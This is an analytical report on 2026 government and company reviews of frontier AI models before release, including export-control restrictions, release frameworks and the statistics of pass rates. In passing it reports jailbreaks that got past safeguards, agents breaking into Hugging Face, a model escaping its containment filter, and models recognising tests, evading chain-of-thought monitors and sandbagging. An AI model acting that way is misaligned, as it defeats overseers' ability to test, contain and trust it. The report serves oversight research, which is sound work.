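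Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

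The letter did not explain the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Once jailbroken, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code.

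Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

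### The delay of GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies received access on 26 June. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

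CAISI continued testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given the model a "green light", and OpenAI released it to the public the next day. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

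A White House official denied that the government had cleared anything, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Although the official described the executive order accurately, after June any developer with a similar model had good reason to ask the government before launching it, and that is enough to create an approval regime by custom.

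### How long the reviews took

The usual figures are 19 days for Anthropic's models and 12 for GPT-5.6. Both depend on which dates one chooses.

| Model | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Export controls, 12 June | Approval for some US organisations, 26 June | 14 days |
| Fable 5 | Export controls, 12 June | Controls lifted, 30 June | 18 days |
| Fable 5 | Export controls, 12 June | Access restored, 1 July | 19 days |
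| GPT-5.6 | Limited launch, 26 June | Reported clearance, 8 July | 12 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited launch, 26 June | Public launch, 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-5.6 | First government preview, about late May | Reported clearance, 8 July | About 6 weeks |

Most of these figures measure how long customers waited, not how long officials spent on the review. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for a month before the limited launch. The figures also don't separate the government's time from the company's. Anthropic spent part of its 18 days training the new classifier, and the FDA would count that time as the applicant's.

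Two delays are also weak evidence of the usual delay. Even if they were a random sample of all the government's reviews, there would be only a 50% chance that the median lies between 12 and 19 days. Each delay would be equally likely to fall above or below the median, so half the time both would fall on the same side of it. They are not a random sample, though, because they became known through the disruption they caused. A review that ended before the planned launch date would probably have gone unreported.

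Reviews continued after July, since a senior official said in September that US testing before foreign testing was policy for every new frontier model. But no review times are available for the September releases. If later reviews prove shorter, it may be because companies have learned what to expect. Altman predicted that OpenAI's next review would be "much smoother" because the company now understood the process. Anthropic has promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, so more of the review would happen before the launch date, when the public would not notice it.

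### Forty evaluations and no known refusal

NIST has not reported what CAISI's evaluations found. Suppose none of the first 40 led to a refusal. If each evaluation independently had the same chance p of leading to a refusal, the chance of no refusals would be (1 − p)^40, which falls to 5% when p is 7.2%. A true refusal rate above about 7% would therefore be unlikely to produce no refusals in 40 evaluations. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of cases, gives nearly the same limit (7.5%).

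The limit rises quickly if fewer of the evaluations were separate decisions about a release.

| Separate decisions, none of them a refusal | 95% upper limit on the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 2 | 78% |

The right number may be well below 40. Some evaluations may have taken place after release, when it was too late to refuse the launch. Others may have covered several versions of one model, and a developer that fixes a problem in one version will usually fix it in the next.

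A more basic problem is that CAISI's evaluators apparently had no power to refuse a model. If so, there would have been zero refusals whether all 40 models were safe or all 40 were dangerous. The 7% limit is then arithmetically correct but does not measure how strict the evaluators were or how good the models were. As with MCAS at Boeing, the evaluators could have found serious problems in many models without those problems appearing in a count of refusals.

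It would be more useful to know how many evaluations found a serious problem, and how many of those problems the developer fixed before release. A count of refusals would also miss any model that a developer shelved because of what CAISI found, just as it misses draft applications that the government drops at the surveillance court. By May, companies had tested some models that they had not released, though most were probably just unfinished.

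In the two known cases from June and July, the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at first but eventually let both companies go ahead. The pass rate is therefore 0% for the first round and 100% for the final outcome. Counting Fable, Mythos and the three versions of GPT-5.6 separately would give five cases, but Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and the government cleared all three versions of GPT-5.6 together.

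With two restrictions in two cases, the 95% lower limit on the restriction rate is 22%, because 0.22 squared is about 5%. Even that is too high if the government also reviewed other models without restricting them. The two cases show that reviews can lead to revisions, since Anthropic added a classifier and OpenAI reported changes. Only Anthropic's revision is public, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI's changes were substantial.

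### Power without a visible standard

The June withdrawal showed that the government can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, in about a day, but it did not show what a model has to do to stay on the market. If the government measured each model's risk and withdrew any model above a fixed limit, a single withdrawal would show only that the limit was below that model's risk. To locate the limit, an outsider would also need to know how risky the model was and which similar models the government left alone.

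Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report, yet neither received such an order. This looks inconsistent if the standard concerned output alone. The government's defenders can reasonably answer that Fable's safeguards keep the public from using the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. A jailbreak that produces something harmless on Fable might therefore lead to one that produces something harmful, whereas a weaker model has less to unlock. Anthropic replies that the technique was narrow and that no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

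Comparing Fable before and after the withdrawal seems more promising, because the government rejected one version and accepted the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* credits a single filter with ending the dispute. If that is right, the standard lies somewhere between the old safeguards and the new ones. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both sets of safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised more early access, staff and computing power for government testing, and any of these could have mattered more than the filter.

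The formal ground for the order does not clarify the standard either. The letter restricted access by foreign nationals, yet Fable returned to users worldwide, and Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the department's concern about foreigners. The restriction was apparently the legal means of stopping the model, not a lasting requirement.

A source told Axios that the government had intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that models "of that caliber" now received such treatment. This suggests a capability threshold that applies to more than one company, and it weakens the theory that the government was only punishing Anthropic, with which it had a separate dispute over military use of its models. However, OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept some customers, while Anthropic got an order after its launch and lost them all.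 With one case per company, the difference could be due to the company, the model or the timing.

The government's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a stable standard. Its testers helped examine Fable's safeguards before the launch, which went ahead. Three days later, the Commerce Department acted on a jailbreak that Amazon had found. The outcome doesn't show how serious the jailbreak was. If it was serious, the earlier testing had missed it or had no way to stop the launch, but if it was minor, the withdrawal was closer to a false refusal.

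The government's power may also be weaker than the episode suggests. The export rules are a "strained fit", according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but they may not cover access to answers that a model has not yet written. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute.

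A company that complies never finds out whether a court would have agreed, and Anthropic had reasons not to fight. Bove points out that the company relies heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to go public. The power to refuse in this regime therefore seems to depend partly on how much a company could lose in a dispute with the government.

### What the government has not disclosed

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was complete. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the testing metrics were also secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework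 covers among the unknowns.

Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued on 1 September to enforce its Freedom of Information Act requests. It wanted the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House cyber office found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, citing national security among its reasons (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*).

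*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read the secret rules are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out. Applicants that know the rules can prepare for them, so large companies may pass more often than small ones even if their models are no safer. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published.

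CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked CAISI's managers to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

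CAISI's budget gives a rough limit on how thorough its evaluations could have been. If it received $10 million a year from August 2024 to May 2026, it had about $17.5 million, or at most $440,000 for each of its 40 or more evaluations. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would pay for about 2,900 hours of work per evaluation, compared with the 7,849 hours the FDA spends on an application for a novel drug. CAISI probably spent less on each evaluation because it also does other work, but other agencies lend it evaluators, and its budget doesn't include the companies' own testing.

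The government has also tried to control which testers see new models first. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House cyber office had asked both companies to keep the models from Britain's AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official said this was standard policy because "they're American companies". AISI had typically tested new models before release.

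A second, independent tester provides one of the few ways to estimate the detection rate, which is needed to measure strictness. Suppose US testers find 12 serious flaws in a model, British testers working separately find 10, and 6 of the flaws are on both lists. The US testers found 6 of the 10 flaws that the British identified, which suggests a detection rate of about 60%. The true rate is probably lower, since both teams will tend to find the easy flaws. The US government may have good security reasons for testing first, but if the company fixes the 12 flaws before the British see the model, the two lists will no longer overlap and can't be used to check the US testers' detection rate.

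### Arbitrary licensing or urgent action

Critics on the left and the right describe the result as a licensing system without a law behind it. Conner argues in the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the withdrawal implicitly threatened every other developer, which would make OpenAI's agreement to a limited launch two weeks later voluntary only in name. He warns that an administration could secretly favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the system "de facto involuntary" and says that the June events confirmed an earlier prediction.

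Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* judges the system more harshly, calling it "arbitrary" and saying officials were probably more annoyed with Anthropic than frightened of Fable. The later restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken the claim about officials' motives but do not refute it.

Defenders of the interventions stress how capable the models are. The administration feared that hostile users would get around Fable's safeguards, and the source who spoke to Axios said officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate protection. If a jailbreak might expose abilities like those of Mythos, waiting for a formal procedure could allow an attack that the government cannot undo. Some critics accept part of this argument. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also thinks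 the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* sees the government benchmark as the foundation a workable mandatory regime would need. But *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* includes the objection that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so classifying how the system works hides it from many of the people it affects.

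Urgency explains why the government might have acted before giving reasons in the first days after 12 June, but not why it had given no full account by November. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but publishing the number of models reviewed would not help a developer cheat or help an attacker. The critics are therefore right that outsiders can't tell whether the review process is arbitrary. They have not shown that it is, because a consistent but secret standard would produce the same public record.

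### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal law in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would reverse the burden of proof in drug approval, since a model would reach the market unless the government proved its case.

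Nearly every model would pass under such a rule, however good the evaluators were. Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which 20 fall below some ordinary standard of safety and 2 of those 20 pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose also that the government can prove its case in court for half of the catastrophic models evaluators identify, and that nobody refuses a safe model.

| Rule | Unsafe models that evaluators identify | Average number blocked | Pass rate |
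|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer can refuse any unsafe model | 80% | 16 | 92% |
| Court must find imminent catastrophic risk | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Court must find imminent catastrophic risk | 80% | 0.8 | 99.6% |
| Court must find imminent catastrophic risk | 100% | 1 | 99.5% |

Under the court rule, replacing useless evaluators with perfect ones lowers the pass rate by only half a percentage point. A 99.5% pass rate would therefore not show that reviewers were lazy. It also would not show that the models were safe, because at least 19 of the 20 unsafe ones would still reach the public unless their developers chose to fix them.

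A court requirement has advantages over what happened in June. The government would have to present evidence for a judge to assess, which would make it harder to use the power against a company for political reasons. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, a judge would clearly have rejected the order against Fable. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but it is the only company so far to have had a model withdrawn in this way.

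The word "imminent" suits a danger already under way better than one that depends on what users will do with a model after its release. Evaluators might be confident that a model would help attackers but unable to say when or where an attack would happen. By the time the government could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, the model might have been public for months. If its weights were public too, the government could not use a court order to recall the copies.

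Few disputes would reach a judge. The government would sue only when it expected to win, and a developer that expected to lose would probably change or withdraw its model first. Court records might then contain no blocked models, even if the threat of a lawsuit had led developers to improve several.

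## AI companies' own release reviews

The company that builds a frontier model also reviews it before release, and it probably does far more of the testing than the government. It has both powers of approval regulation, because it can require any test and can refuse to release the model, but it is also the applicant. Outsiders learn about the review mainly from the system card, a document in which the developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Companies rarely publish system cards for models they hold back, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

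### From threshold to sign-off

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all start from capability thresholds, which describe the abilities a model would need to create a serious new danger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones.

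The company tests the model against these thresholds during development and before release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies also tend to commit the company to not underestimating a model's abilities in tests, and to set conditions for halting development.

OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The threshold therefore determines only when OpenAI must add safeguards, while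 its leadership decides whether they are sufficient for release.

A review just before release comes too late for some dangers, because a model that can break into computers is a risk as soon as staff start running it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company had already begun to do this with GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff could use the model only after it had gone through alignment tests, which check whether it stays within what people have authorised, and at first only some staff had access.

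### Why "pass" and "fail" fit badly

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It then concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest in its framework, and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

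The test measured what the model could do, while OpenAI's decision was about what users could do with it, so this was not simply an approval after a failed test. OpenAI added protections against cyberattacks and monitoring for unauthorised actions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber abilities.

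A company can also release the same model on different terms to different users. Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations. The pass rate is 50% if these are counted as two products considered for general release, and 100% if they are counted as one model.

The number of thresholds crossed is no better as a measure of strictness, because it rises as models become more capable, however careful the review is. If a powerful model that crosses a threshold would help with half of all dangerous requests, and its safeguards block 99% of that help, users get help with 0.5% of dangerous requests. A weaker model that stays below the threshold and has no special safeguards might help with 5%, ten times as many, although each piece of help would probably be less dangerous.

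### What outside testers saw

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. It is hard to say whether outside testers get more time now. The table covers eight releases from 2026 and draws mainly on the companies' system cards, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6. "Undisclosed" means that the detail is missing from the summary of the release or the test, but the full cards are much longer and may include it.

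| Release | Outside testers and access | Days they had | Thresholds | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Large increase in capabilities | No general release; a few partners use it for cyber defence |
| GPT-5.5, April | UK AISI tested cyber abilities and safeguards, but could not verify the final safeguards | Undisclosed | Probably High in cyber | OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI got past them |
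| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | METR; access undisclosed | Undisclosed | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 judged not crossed | Fable for the public with strong safeguards, Mythos for selected organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR had the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning | Undisclosed | High in cyber and biology | Limited launch at the government's request |
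| Claude Opus 5, July | UK AISI tested it on a cyber range (a practice network) | Undisclosed | Chemical and biological risk judged no higher than Mythos 5's | Same protections against these weapons as Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Gray Swan, a testing company, and others attacked it | Undisclosed | Critical in cyber, at first "cannot rule out" | Slower release, new safeguards, limited access at first |
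| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | METR; access undisclosed | Undisclosed | AI research risk judged low; alignment risk raised from "very low" to "low" | Fable 5.1 kept the biological safeguards of Fable 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | UK AISI; access undisclosed | Undisclosed | Critical in cyber, High in biology and self-improvement | More safeguards and changes to which requests it refuses |

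The lack of published review times is striking, given that the FDA publishes how long it spent on each new drug. But review times alone would not reveal much. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of dangerous request. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. AISI was unable to check the final version properly, and an extra week with the earlier version would not have changed that.

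The terms of a test can matter as much as its length. METR (2026) got unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything.

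A judgement that a model has not crossed a threshold can also be close. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was below CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In a table of crossed and uncrossed thresholds, Mythos 5 would look the same as a model far below CB-2. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz agreed with it but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

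### METR and Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models in August 2026. The next month, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk from automated AI research as low. The model was much less capable than the company's human researchers, and its effect on the speed of internal research was in line with the existing trend. The findings from METR's tests of the model were consistent with this.

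In November, after seeing internal data from the company, METR reviewed the August report and concluded that it had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

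The September and November findings are compatible, since METR first tested one model and later assessed the pace of a whole company. Together they suggest that evaluators can learn things from internal records that they would not learn from more time with a finished model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, though they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

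Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's criticism may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

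Anthropic has since gone beyond one-off access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

### What caused the pauses and delays

The companies held back several models and training runs in 2026. Only delays caused by a review show that reviews can stop a model, so the table separates delays caused by test results from those caused by incidents and policy choices.

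| What the company held back | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (general release) | From April | Test results |
| GPT-6 Astra (release) | August to 3 September | Test result |
| OpenAI's large training run | August, restarted on the 28th | Incident and test result |
| OpenAI's most capable models (training and evaluation) | 20 September to 1 October | Incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (release) | Announced 28 September | Concerns about its behaviour, probably from tests |
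| Anthropic's next model (pretraining) | November to January | Policy choice |
| Anthropic's new frontier models (general release) | Announced 30 November | Policy choice |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the early evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after introducing new security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

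The September pause followed another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are real improvements, but the pause is poor evidence of strict review because OpenAI had approved the training environment before the model escaped from it.

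The clearest refusal was of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later and compared that model with GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 is the corrected version of GPT-6.1, the refusal was in effect a successful request for revision. A list of OpenAI's releases would show the approvals of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 but omit the refusal of GPT-6.1.

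Companies can also benefit from publicly holding a model back. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lose customers. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The concerns about the model may still have been serious, but one announced delay does not show how many similar models the company approved.

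Anthropic's training delay was different because there was no model to test yet. Amodei put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the decision was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

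Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much lower estimate of the effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where he works, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, which probably explains part of the gap between 42 days and three. The length of a pause can therefore be a poor measure of its effect, just as the length of a drug review is a poor measure of the hours spent on it.

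Amodei also paused general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve, which he presents as a voluntary step. This pause is closer to a release review than the training delay is, because it depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders will need to know what improvement ended the pause before they can judge how strict it was.

### Models that recognise a test

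A test of behaviour is informative only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Fortune, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but saw an urgent need for more realistic tests.

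*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested (evaluation awareness) than GPT-6 Astra did. The newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought in some tests.

To see how much this can matter, let m be the share of real tasks in which a model misbehaves and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and normally otherwise, then

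misbehaviour seen in tests = m(1 − r).

| Model | Misbehaves in real use | Tests it recognises | Misbehaviour seen in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Newer, no better | 1% | 75% | 0.25% |
| Newer and worse | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |

The worst model has the best score. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.2% figure more precise but no closer to 2%.

OpenAI's figures are open to this objection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That could be a real improvement, or Astra could have recognised more of the tasks as simulated. The simulation used real internal tasks, which should be harder to tell from ordinary work than invented ones, and this makes the second explanation less likely. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra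 on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

This worry is reasonable, but more signs of awareness do not prove that behaviour changed, because a model can mention that it is probably in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tries to separate awareness from changed behaviour. It uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. A week after release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that it counts only what the model writes in its chain of thought. The count therefore excludes cases in which a model recognises a test but does not write that down, and Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra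 already did this.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a weaker check than it used to be. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Astra could also deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging) without the monitors noticing. These results come mostly from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so they don't establish that it tends to do so without being told.

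A model can't easily fake an ability, so the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity is solid. A finding that a model stayed below a threshold is weaker, because the model may have been sandbagging, or hiding its ability. Mowshowitz mentions this concern about one set of biology tests, on which GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, though he doubts that the model deserves the Critical label in biology.

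OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it detects a fault only after the model has begun to act on it.

### Fixing faults before the final review

The companies' best answer to a high pass rate is that they find faults during development, when they can still change the model, so there is little reason to refuse release at the final review. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI noticed that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak and changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April and said that the findings would inform the safeguards of later models. Fable 5 followed two months later with strong safeguards.

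However, if a developer repeatedly tests and repairs a model using the same questions, the model may learn to handle those questions and little else. To guard against this, OpenAI took half of the attacks in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra from an automated attacker that it had not used to create training data. Astra still refused most of those attacks, which is better evidence of a real repair than a high score on familiar attacks would be.

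Amodei adds that when one company adopts a responsible practice, it attracts recruits and sometimes customers, and its competitors copy it. He calls this the "Race to the Top." This dynamic gives companies a reason to review their models carefully, especially where outsiders can see the result. The argument is less reassuring about choices that outsiders can't see, such as how many attempts a model needed to pass an internal test.

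Critics point out that the reviewer has a stake in the result. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend stronger safeguards, but the leaders who can reject its advice are also responsible for revenue and the next launch. Boeing's delegated staff worked under similar pressure, although the FAA still issued the certificate. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with openly reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level in self-improvement, but he doubts that the added safeguards would be enough when most needed. He also notes that the fix for the jailbreak problem was partial.

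Both sides can be right, because a company can fix faults early and still be biased in its final decision. A company will readily repair a fault that takes a day to fix. Its interests affect the decision most when a fault is uncertain, the repair would take months and a competitor is about to launch. OpenAI does sometimes decide against release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not published the standard that model failed to meet, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same one.

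## What regulators and companies could publish

A regulator knows how many applications it received, when each one changed hands and what it asked applicants to change. A company that reviews its own models has the same information about them. Publishing these figures would take little effort, and outsiders would learn much more from them than from a pass rate and an average review time. Measuring the detection rate takes more work because someone has to test the reviewer.

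### Seven measures

| What to publish | What it reveals | How someone could game it | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's submissions: withdrawn, refused, approved with changes, approved unchanged, pending | Applicants who drop out, and the first-round pass rate | Turn weak applicants away before they formally apply | The regulator, or the company for its own models |
| Revision requests, graded by what they changed | Whether reviewers find faults that matter | Grade trivial requests as serious | The reviewer, with an outsider regrading a sample |
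| Days with the reviewer and with the applicant, for every case | Queues, slow applicants and rushed decisions | Stop the clock with a trivial question | The reviewer, from dated records |
| Staff hours, and the share of tests the reviewer ran | Effort, and reliance on the applicant | Log hours generously, or run many cheap tests | The reviewer |
| Serious harms after approval, by route and speed of review | False approvals | Define harm narrowly, or fail to look for it | An incident investigator |
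| Planted defects found, and false alarms on clean products | The detection rate and the false refusal rate | Plant easy defects, or warn the reviewers | An independent tester |
| Blind second reviews and random audits | Whether the decision depends on the product or on the reviewer | Show the second team the first decision, or pick tidy files | An auditor |

The count should start with the first draft or test version that the reviewer sees, because otherwise refusals can move into an informal stage that nobody counts. It should also follow each year's submissions until nearly all of them have an outcome. China's regulator, which already names every service it accepts, could add the number of applications and refusals in a few lines.

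Regulators and companies should sort revision requests into at least four grades, according to whether the applicant changed the product, ran a new test, accepted narrower terms or corrected paperwork. An applicant could still leave in an obvious fault for the reviewer to find, so written descriptions of a few requests would help readers judge the grades.

A regulator should publish the full distribution of its review times, because an average doesn't show whether approvals cluster just before a deadline. It should also report harm rates for those last-minute approvals separately from the rest, with the number of approvals in each group and how long it has tracked their outcomes.

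The FDA already routinely publishes some of this information, including staff hours and round-by-round histories for drugs, as well as the number of applications filed in each review division.

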